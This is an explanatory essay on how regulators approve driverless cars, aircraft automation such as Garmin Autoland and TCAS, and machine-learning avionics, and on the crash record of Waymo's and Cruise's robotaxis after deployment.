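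The claim about people who step into the road depends on how quickly the taxi can stop. Suppose it needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and start braking, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It stops in about 22 metres from 35 mph and about 12 metres from 25 mph. If parked vans hide the pavement until the taxi is 15 metres away, it has to slow down to about 25 mph on such streets. In light rain, the brakes might slow it by only 5 metres per second every second, and it would need about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph. That speed is therefore slightly too high for light rain, in which the company also wants permission to operate. The company can find and correct this problem without anyone being hit.

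The company can then estimate how often the taxi would hit somebody. Suppose its road data show that a person steps out at close range once every 10,000 miles. The company simulates 9,000 such events, and the taxi avoids a collision in all of them. By the rule of three, the taxi fails in at most 1 in 3,000 of these events. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one collision of this kind every 30 million miles. Establishing the same limit from road testing alone would take 90 million miles without such a collision.

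In this way, a safety case can support a claim that road tests can't. The company breaks a rare event into a fairly common situation and a rare failure, and measures each separately. The result depends on the assumptions, though. If real people step out in ways the simulation doesn't include, the 1 in 3,000 may be badly wrong, and running another million simulations wouldn't help.

The calculation leaves out hazards that nobody thought of. California's rules allow but don't require a company to explain how its testing covers "unknown unsafe scenarios". A company can test for these only indirectly, for instance by checking whether its road tests still turn up surprises. Reuters (2026) reported that Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke. The recall came after NHTSA had written to the industry about driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.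 Smoke is common near fires, and the recall shows why a safety case needs revision after the cars are on the road.

### Who checks the argument

The DMV reviews the safety case and can choose to consult outside experts. Companies submit a "comprehensive description" of the case. The department decided not to ask for all the supporting evidence because it could be highly technical and voluminous. A reviewer may therefore read that 9,000 simulations went well but not see them, though the department can ask for more information.

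The public sees less of the evidence than regulators do. The DMV publishes the places, times, speeds and weather conditions each permit covers, and gives public notice before it grants a deployment permit. When companies worried about outside experts reading their safety cases, the department said contracts would keep the contents confidential, according to Covington. Some companies have chosen to publish their methods. Waymo has described how it decides that its cars are ready, and the trucking company Aurora has published the framework of its safety case. A framework lists the claims a company intends to support, but readers can't judge from it whether the evidence supports them.

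The main criticism of safety cases is that the applicant writes them. A company arguing that its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this objection to safety cases in general and argues that safety engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, and an outside adviser had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the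 safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

Defenders reply that only the developer knows the system well enough to write the argument. A regulator with a few dozen staff could not work out by itself how a robotaxi might fail. Writing the argument down also lets critics challenge assumptions that would otherwise stay in engineers' heads, such as the braking rate in the example above. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on the main risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases".

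The reply works only if someone competent and independent challenges the argument. In the IDx-DR trial, the company also paid for the evidence, but an outside contractor kept the results from it and an independent centre graded the images. California's rules for driverless cars have no real equivalent. The company drives the test miles, chooses the methods and describes the results, and the DMV can bring in experts but doesn't have to. Making outside review compulsory and publishing the reviewers' conclusions would answer much of the criticism without revealing trade secrets.

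### Other American states and the federal government

Most states require far less. Florida lets companies run driverless cars without applying for a permit, as long as they meet conditions on insurance and equipment. Arizona requires written statements that the car can obey traffic laws and stop safely if it fails, and a plan for dealing with the police. A 2025 Texas law introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but it relies on similar statements by the company and doesn't require a set number of test miles.

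According to CBT News, Tesla ran a limited robotaxi service in Austin, where the state required less of it, while its Bay Area service used human drivers. Tesla may have other reasons for treating the two places differently, but in California it can't remove the driver without a further permit.

The federal government regulates how vehicles are built, but carmakers certify their own compliance. A company that puts its driving software into an ordinary car therefore needs no federal decision on how well the software drives. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but it neither approves nor comments on them. According to Covington, most of them describe the product at a high level.

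Companies need federal permission when the vehicle itself doesn't meet a federal standard. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, so it couldn't comply with rules that assumed a human driver. In August 2025, NHTSA let the company demonstrate the vehicle on public roads but not charge for rides. In July 2026, the agency granted the first commercial exemption for such a vehicle, allowing up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

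To get the exemption, Zoox had to show that its vehicle was as safe as one that complied with the waived standards. Roy (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems exceeded that requirement. Morrison added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The agency also required extra reports on crashes and on vehicles that stop where they shouldn't.

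The comparison for the exemption was between a vehicle with conventional controls and one without, so the exemption is not a finding that Zoox's software drives as well as a person. Zoox also still had to meet each state's requirements. In California, it needed deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC (Quartz, 2026).

Even this federal check may disappear for future designs. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for steering wheels and brake pedals in driverless cars, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). The SELF-DRIVE Act, before Congress in May 2026, would stop states from restricting automated vehicles whose makers have developed a safety case. The quality of the review would then matter even more, because California could no longer add its own conditions.

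### The United Nations rules and the model of a careful driver

European countries, Japan and many others approve vehicles under shared technical regulations from a United Nations forum in Geneva, and they generally accept one another's approvals. The United States takes part in the forum but doesn't use this approval system.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, was the first UN regulation to cover Level 3 driving. It applies to cars that keep their lane on motorways without supervision. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but an amendment raised it to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The manufacturer must document its safety analysis. An approval authority, or a technical service acting for the authority, audits that analysis and tests the car on a track and on the road. California relies instead on the company's own tests.

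For some situations, the regulation's guidance also compares the automated car with a model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. If the modelled driver could have avoided the crash, the automated car should avoid it too.

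A regulator can test this in an afternoon, whereas comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But the model covers only a few kinds of emergency. It doesn't help a regulator judge whether a car will respond correctly to a police officer's hand signals or a stopped school bus.

In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft of a wider regulation for automated driving, including cars without a driver, and sent it to the main forum for a vote due in June. Under the draft, makers would have to present a safety case and show that they manage safety properly throughout the company. Authorities would audit both and test the vehicle, and makers would have to monitor their cars in use and report problems. The draft comes closer than California's rules to requiring someone outside the company to check the evidence.

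### Germany: approval of the car and of the streets

Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows Level 4 vehicles in regular traffic within approved areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority first decides whether the vehicle meets the technical requirements. The responsible state authority then decides whether the streets in the proposed area are suitable. The owner can register the vehicle for driverless use only after both approvals.

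In Germany, the maker has to supply a risk assessment, a safety concept for the vehicle's functions and evidence that its electronics are secure against attack. The federal authority can examine the vehicle itself or call in experts. Germany, like California, sets no maximum death rate, but it involves an authority that knows the local roads in the decision, which California does not.

German law also requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who doesn't drive or continuously watch the road. The car makes ordinary driving decisions without this person's sign-off. But if it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor must approve before the car carries it out. The supervisor must also be able to switch the system off.

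European Union rules from 2022 offer another route, under which fully automated vehicles can get approval valid across the bloc. Makers could initially sell no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year this way. The rules in effect require a safety case, along with an audit of the maker's safety management and tests by independent technical services.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

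Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The standard of a careful and competent driver is attractive but hard to measure, because nobody publishes a death rate for such drivers. British roads are safer than American ones, with about 1,600 deaths a year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing parity with that average would take around 600 million miles without a death. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the distance doubles to 1.2 billion. British regulators will therefore have to judge safety from scenario tests and safety cases,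 much as the UN does.

Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and operators of vehicles with no responsible person on board need a separate licence. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a permit scheme for small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to the spring of 2026.

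A taxi-like service under that scheme needs consent from the local authority that licenses taxis, which in London is Transport for London. San Diego's transport agency asked California for a similar power and didn't get it. Local consent lets an authority raise problems that a national regulator might miss, such as a street where stalled cars would block buses. It also lets a city refuse a service to protect its taxi drivers, even if the cars are safe.

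### China: city permits and national approval

In China, cities issue most of the permits for driverless taxis. Companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai have moved from tests with a safety driver to paid rides without one in several cities. The stages and requirements vary by city, and some cities, including Shenzhen and Beijing, have passed their own laws on driverless vehicles.

Under national guidelines from 2021, vehicles must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road testing in an area, without breaking traffic laws or causing an accident, before they can carry passengers or goods there in trial services. Companies must also submit test reports and a risk management plan. Cities can demand more, and usually require further testing before they let a company remove the safety driver.

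China's central government decides on cars that people can buy. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for a restricted trial. A Changan model could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

The national minimum of 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) is roughly one-eightieth of California's minimum for a single stage. By the rule of three, driving that distance without causing an accident would be compatible with causing an average of one every 330 kilometres.

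## Design certification: aircraft systems that act for the pilot or take priority over a controller

Aviation authorities set a maximum rate of fatal failures for airliner systems, while California and Germany set none for driverless cars. Any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Test flights can't demonstrate this, just as test miles can't for driverless cars, so manufacturers make the case by analysing the design. Regulators have used this method to certify a system that lands an aircraft by itself, and another whose instructions pilots must follow even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

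### How engineers show that a failure is rare enough

Engineers list the ways in which each function could fail and classify every failure by its worst likely effect. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how strictly they must develop any software involved. These are the usual limits for large airliners:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level |
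|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The strictest limit, one failure per billion flight hours, comes from the accident record of earlier airliners. They had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators therefore limited catastrophic failures across all of an aircraft's systems to one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. Small aircraft have looser limits, up to one failure per million hours for the simplest single-engine types.

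By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can keep it flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 100 hours. The chance that it is already broken is then about 1 in 2,000 on average, and the chance of losing both rises to 1 in 200 million per hour, five times the limit. Checking every ten hours would bring it back within the limit, at 1 in 2 billion.

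This calculation doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake produces the same wrong answer every time the same conditions arise, on every computer running the program. The main software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for how developers work rather than a failure probability. There are 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the developers need at least three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. Only the first should set off the warning. If the tests never reach some of the code, either a requirement is missing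 or the code shouldn't be there.

None of this measures how often Level A software fails. Regulators infer from decades of good experience that careful development leaves few dangerous mistakes.

The method also depends on classifying failures correctly. In the 737 MAX, Boeing installed conventional software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation within seconds, so it did not class one as catastrophic. In 2018 and 2019, the software worked as specified but responded to false sensor readings on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people.

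### Garmin's Autoland

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, but their pilots choose the runway, set up the approach and watch the landing. Autoland, from the American avionics company Garmin, does all of this in smaller aircraft when the pilot can't. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved it in May 2020, for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop.

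A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. It can also start by itself, for example when the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport within range, based on distance, weather, wind, terrain and runway length, and plans a route. It broadcasts its plans over the radio in a synthetic voice and tells the passengers what is happening. It lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Nobody approves the choice of airport, so Autoland has decision authority, although a pilot can switch it off at any time.

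Autoland is conventional, rule-based software. Garmin's engineers wrote the rules for choosing an airport, and they can trace a bad choice to a particular rule or piece of data. This is why the FAA could certify it under the existing method, one aircraft type at a time.

The safety analysis for such a system has to cover the danger that it fails when the pilot needs it and the danger that it takes over from a healthy pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and that Autoland fails on one attempt in 100. Together these would cause a crash once in 100 million flight hours. Without Autoland, every such incapacitation would probably be fatal, so even a moderately reliable system would prevent most of the deaths. An unneeded takeover could happen on any flight, so it has to be much rarer, and the pilot needs an easy way to regain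 control.

Outsiders know more about the method than about Garmin's results because the FAA does not publish a summary of the evidence for this kind of approval. The FDA does publish such summaries for medical devices.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 built in 1984. According to King Air Magazine, a workshop had fitted the system that February. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported that the twin-engine aircraft was flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland engaged automatically.

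The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They could have switched Autoland off, but chose to leave it on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The aircraft landed safely. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reported that it flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

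Autoland radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator later said neither pilot was, according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The mistake did no harm here because controllers would have cleared the way regardless.

The landing showed that Autoland can work outside a test flight. But it is little evidence of reliability, because a system that failed 95% of the time would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 20. The situation also wasn't quite the emergency Autoland is designed for, since two pilots were watching and could have taken over.

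### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Nearly all airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is also conventional software. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out their distance, altitude and closing speed. If a collision looks possible, it first warns the pilots. Some 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, it tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

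Suppose TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend 25 seconds before their aircraft pass. If each crew responds after 5 seconds and settles into a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft will have moved about 460 feet by the time they pass, which adds about 920 feet of separation. If both descend at that rate instead, they gain no separation.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. In Zurich, a controller working alone at two workstations noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's captain followed the controller, who repeated the instruction,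 so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

The captain's choice was partly defensible. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and contradictory in places. Some of the documents available to crews described it as a backup to air traffic control, and the international procedures left room for the pilot's own judgement. The same conflict had almost caused a collision between two aircraft over Japan in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were hurt in the near miss.

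In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over.

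Two accounts of confused crews would be thin support for such a rule. Most of the quantitative evidence came from simulations of large numbers of encounters between aircraft. ICAO's technical standard expresses the required performance as a share of the collisions that would happen without TCAS:

- If the other aircraft has no TCAS, at most 18% of the collisions may remain.
- If the other aircraft has it but the crew doesn't respond, the limit is 32%.
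- If both crews respond, the limit is 4%.

A crew that ignores TCAS can be more dangerous than one without it, because the units on the two aircraft have already coordinated their manoeuvres. TCAS also has better information than the controller, whose radar picture may be several seconds old and who may not know which instruction TCAS has just given the crew.

The simulations assume that pilots respond promptly, but many don't. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that in radar records from the Boston area, only about 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes, and nearly a quarter moved in the opposite direction. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe.

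The version of TCAS in use at Überlingen could reverse an instruction if the other crew did the wrong thing, but it didn't do so when the two aircraft were at almost the same height. A later version corrected this weakness, and the European Union made that version compulsory for existing airliners from December 2015.

A pilot usually still flies the manoeuvre because TCAS has so little information about the rest of the situation. It can't detect aircraft without a working transponder or determine whether a damaged aircraft can climb, and warnings about the ground or an imminent stall take priority over it. The pilot can refuse a dangerous instruction but must otherwise carry it out, without a choice about whether to approve it. Flying the manoeuvre by hand is also becoming optional. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies it while the pilots watch.

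### Why machine learning doesn't fit

Engineers have also tried using neural networks for collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, a newer system for drones, looks up the best manoeuvre in a very large table, and researchers trained small networks to replace the table and save memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early versions of these networks. Such a proof covers every input in a given range, whereas a test covers only one. However, it covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and proving them becomes much harder as networks grow.

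*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains why conventional certification fails with neural networks. The three engineers work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all want to sell such systems. A network learns its behaviour from examples, so no written requirement corresponds to any one of its internal numbers. Measuring how much of the program the tests have run also becomes pointless. Every input activates the whole network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

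Regulators therefore want evidence about the training data and how the network performs on new data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *learning assurance*. Developers have to define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it, and test the network on separate data. They also have to put a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on data it was not trained on, and show that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained.

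### What EASA and the FAA propose

EASA limits machine learning according to how much harm a failure could cause and how much authority the system has. To limit harm, it will initially accept no learned component at assurance levels A or B, the two highest, Bezzecchi and colleagues report. They attribute this to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. The flying time needed to demonstrate safety also supports this limit. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day could show in ten months that a major failure is rare enough, but would need 10,000 times as long for a catastrophic one.

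EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by authority, starting with Level 0 for background analysis unconnected to any decision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains how the agency divides Level 3.

| Level | Who decides | Status of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with the AI's help | Formal proposal, November 2025 |
| 2 | The AI may decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it | Formal proposal, November 2025 |
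| 3A | The AI, while a remote person can step in when alerted | Concept paper, June 2026 |
| 3B | The AI, with no person involved | Concept paper, June 2026 |

Even the rules for Levels 1 and 2 are unfinished. The public comment period on the formal proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The concept paper isn't binding, and EASA (2026) announced it as a way to explore operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

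Approvals may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expected Level 3B approvals in 2050. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it opposes giving AI "operational authority, even limited" where safety is at stake. Pilots must already obey TCAS, but engineers can inspect its rules, and the association objects partly to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

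In the concept paper, EASA also suggests lowering the required assurance by one level if an AI clearly makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might do and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. The case for Autoland is similar, because without it there may be nobody able to fly the aircraft.

The **FAA** has no equivalent set of levels. It agrees on acceptable evidence for each project, starting with systems that can do little harm. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow it, and the software is at Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the case as proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning, but so far it proves this only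 for advice that a pilot can safely ignore.

Like EASA, the FAA is starting with models that stop learning before they enter service. Its 2024 roadmap calls these "learned" rather than "learning" AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A system that kept changing in flight would soon differ from the version that was certified.

Both agencies are helping to write a common standard, ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presented a draft to an FAA meeting. That draft covers only models trained beforehand on labelled examples, and nothing above Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was planned for June 2026, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the document was still a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December. The FAA's main reservation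 is that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model, while the agency wants more evidence about how the finished model behaves.

One way around these limits is run-time assurance, in which simpler, conventional software monitors a neural network and switches to a safe backup if the network's output crosses a set boundary. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a US research project, assessed this approach but still called for new standards specific to AI. EASA does not let developers claim a lower assurance level for a network just because it is part of a larger system.

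The restrictions therefore depend on how engineers build the software as well as what it does. Autoland already chooses a runway and lands with nobody at the controls. A neural network doing the same job would count as Level 3, for which EASA has proposed no binding rules, and its failure could kill everyone on board. The concept paper covers large language models, under strict limits on the harm they could do, but puts artificial general intelligence outside what EASA can currently certify.

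## What happened after approval

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for outsiders to check the company's safety claims against its crash record. Its injury record is better than any testing before launch could have established. There is less evidence on autonomous eye screening. More patients get tested when a clinic has the software, but few researchers have measured how much disease it misses in everyday use.

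### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own safety researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments than human drivers would have had. The biggest difference was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87–99%). Waymo was not significantly worse than the human benchmark in any of the 11 crash types.

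The researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They raised the injury crash count to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. The figures for both Waymo and human drivers include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

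Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85) |
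| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85) |

The real uncertainty is larger, because the benchmark depends on assumptions. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The count of serious crashes may also be slightly low, since it leaves out crashes for which Waymo hasn't yet obtained a police report. But if the true number were six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

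An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached similar conclusions by a different method. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 64 of Waymo's crashes met that test. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (60–75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%).

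Nearly half of the Waymos in those 64 crashes were empty, which explains some of the drop in injuries. It can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

The two analyses differ most on San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, which covers the whole urban area, is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS benchmark only to about 1.9. Waymo has a good reason to give dense districts more weight, since its cars mostly drive there, but the size of the benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on that choice. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco.

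Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that the IIHS team studied, another vehicle hit a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo hit another vehicle twice.

Even the IIHS researchers had to rely on Waymo for mileage data. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but that can't show how often any company's cars crash. Waymo's good results therefore can't be extended to Zoox or Tesla.

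### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to reach a statistically significant conclusion about deaths. It has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 273 million that a fleet would need to drive without any deaths to show parity with human drivers. But in 2025, at least two people died in crashes in which other vehicles hit a driverless Waymo.

The IIHS data allow a rough comparison with human drivers, who were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate given earlier partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Even if its true rate were the same as the human one, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The actual count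 of two is therefore encouraging but doesn't quite rule out a rate equal to that of human drivers.

More driving could show fairly soon whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate, 500 million miles of driving would produce 11 fatal crashes, so four or fewer would be a statistically significant improvement. Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027 even if it only kept up its average pace since January 2025.

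Some of the deaths will be weak evidence of how well the cars drive. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts such crashes because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

### Failures that crash rates leave out

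Crash rates don't include violations that cause no crash, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before.

Austin's school district soon documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had already installed new software on all the recalled vehicles.

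The new software didn't solve the problem. By late January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations, some after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, began its own inquiry, which includes incidents on 12 and 14 January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened another review, covering 2,895 vehicles, to decide whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

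Waymo may still pass school buses illegally less often than human drivers do. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that motorists do so roughly 40 million times a year, or about 12 times per million miles. Austin and Atlanta together recorded 29 cases involving Waymo, about one for every million miles it had driven in those cities by June 2026. Bus cameras miss some violations, and the survey figure is a crude extrapolation, so the gap could be much smaller.

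But human drivers make these mistakes separately, while Waymo's cars share the same software. One good update could correct the whole fleet overnight, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do, but a faulty update leaves every car with the problem. In this case, Waymo believed it had fixed the problem when it hadn't.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In another recall, NHTSA described software that could let a car slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

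Emergency services have complained about driverless cars for years. San Francisco's fire department had already logged more than 50 cases of interference in 2023 when the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides around the clock that August. In July 2026, NHTSA told the industry that it had found a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas had just tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, and now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). A CNN investigation, summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

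Nobody publishes a rate for these incidents, for robotaxis or for human drivers. If a stalled Waymo delays an ambulance by two minutes and the patient dies, the death won't appear in Waymo's crash figures. Such cases are probably few compared with the hundreds of injury crashes Waymo appears to have avoided, but no data exist to confirm this.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

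An attentive human driver might also have hit her, but most people would have realised she was under the car and stayed where they were.

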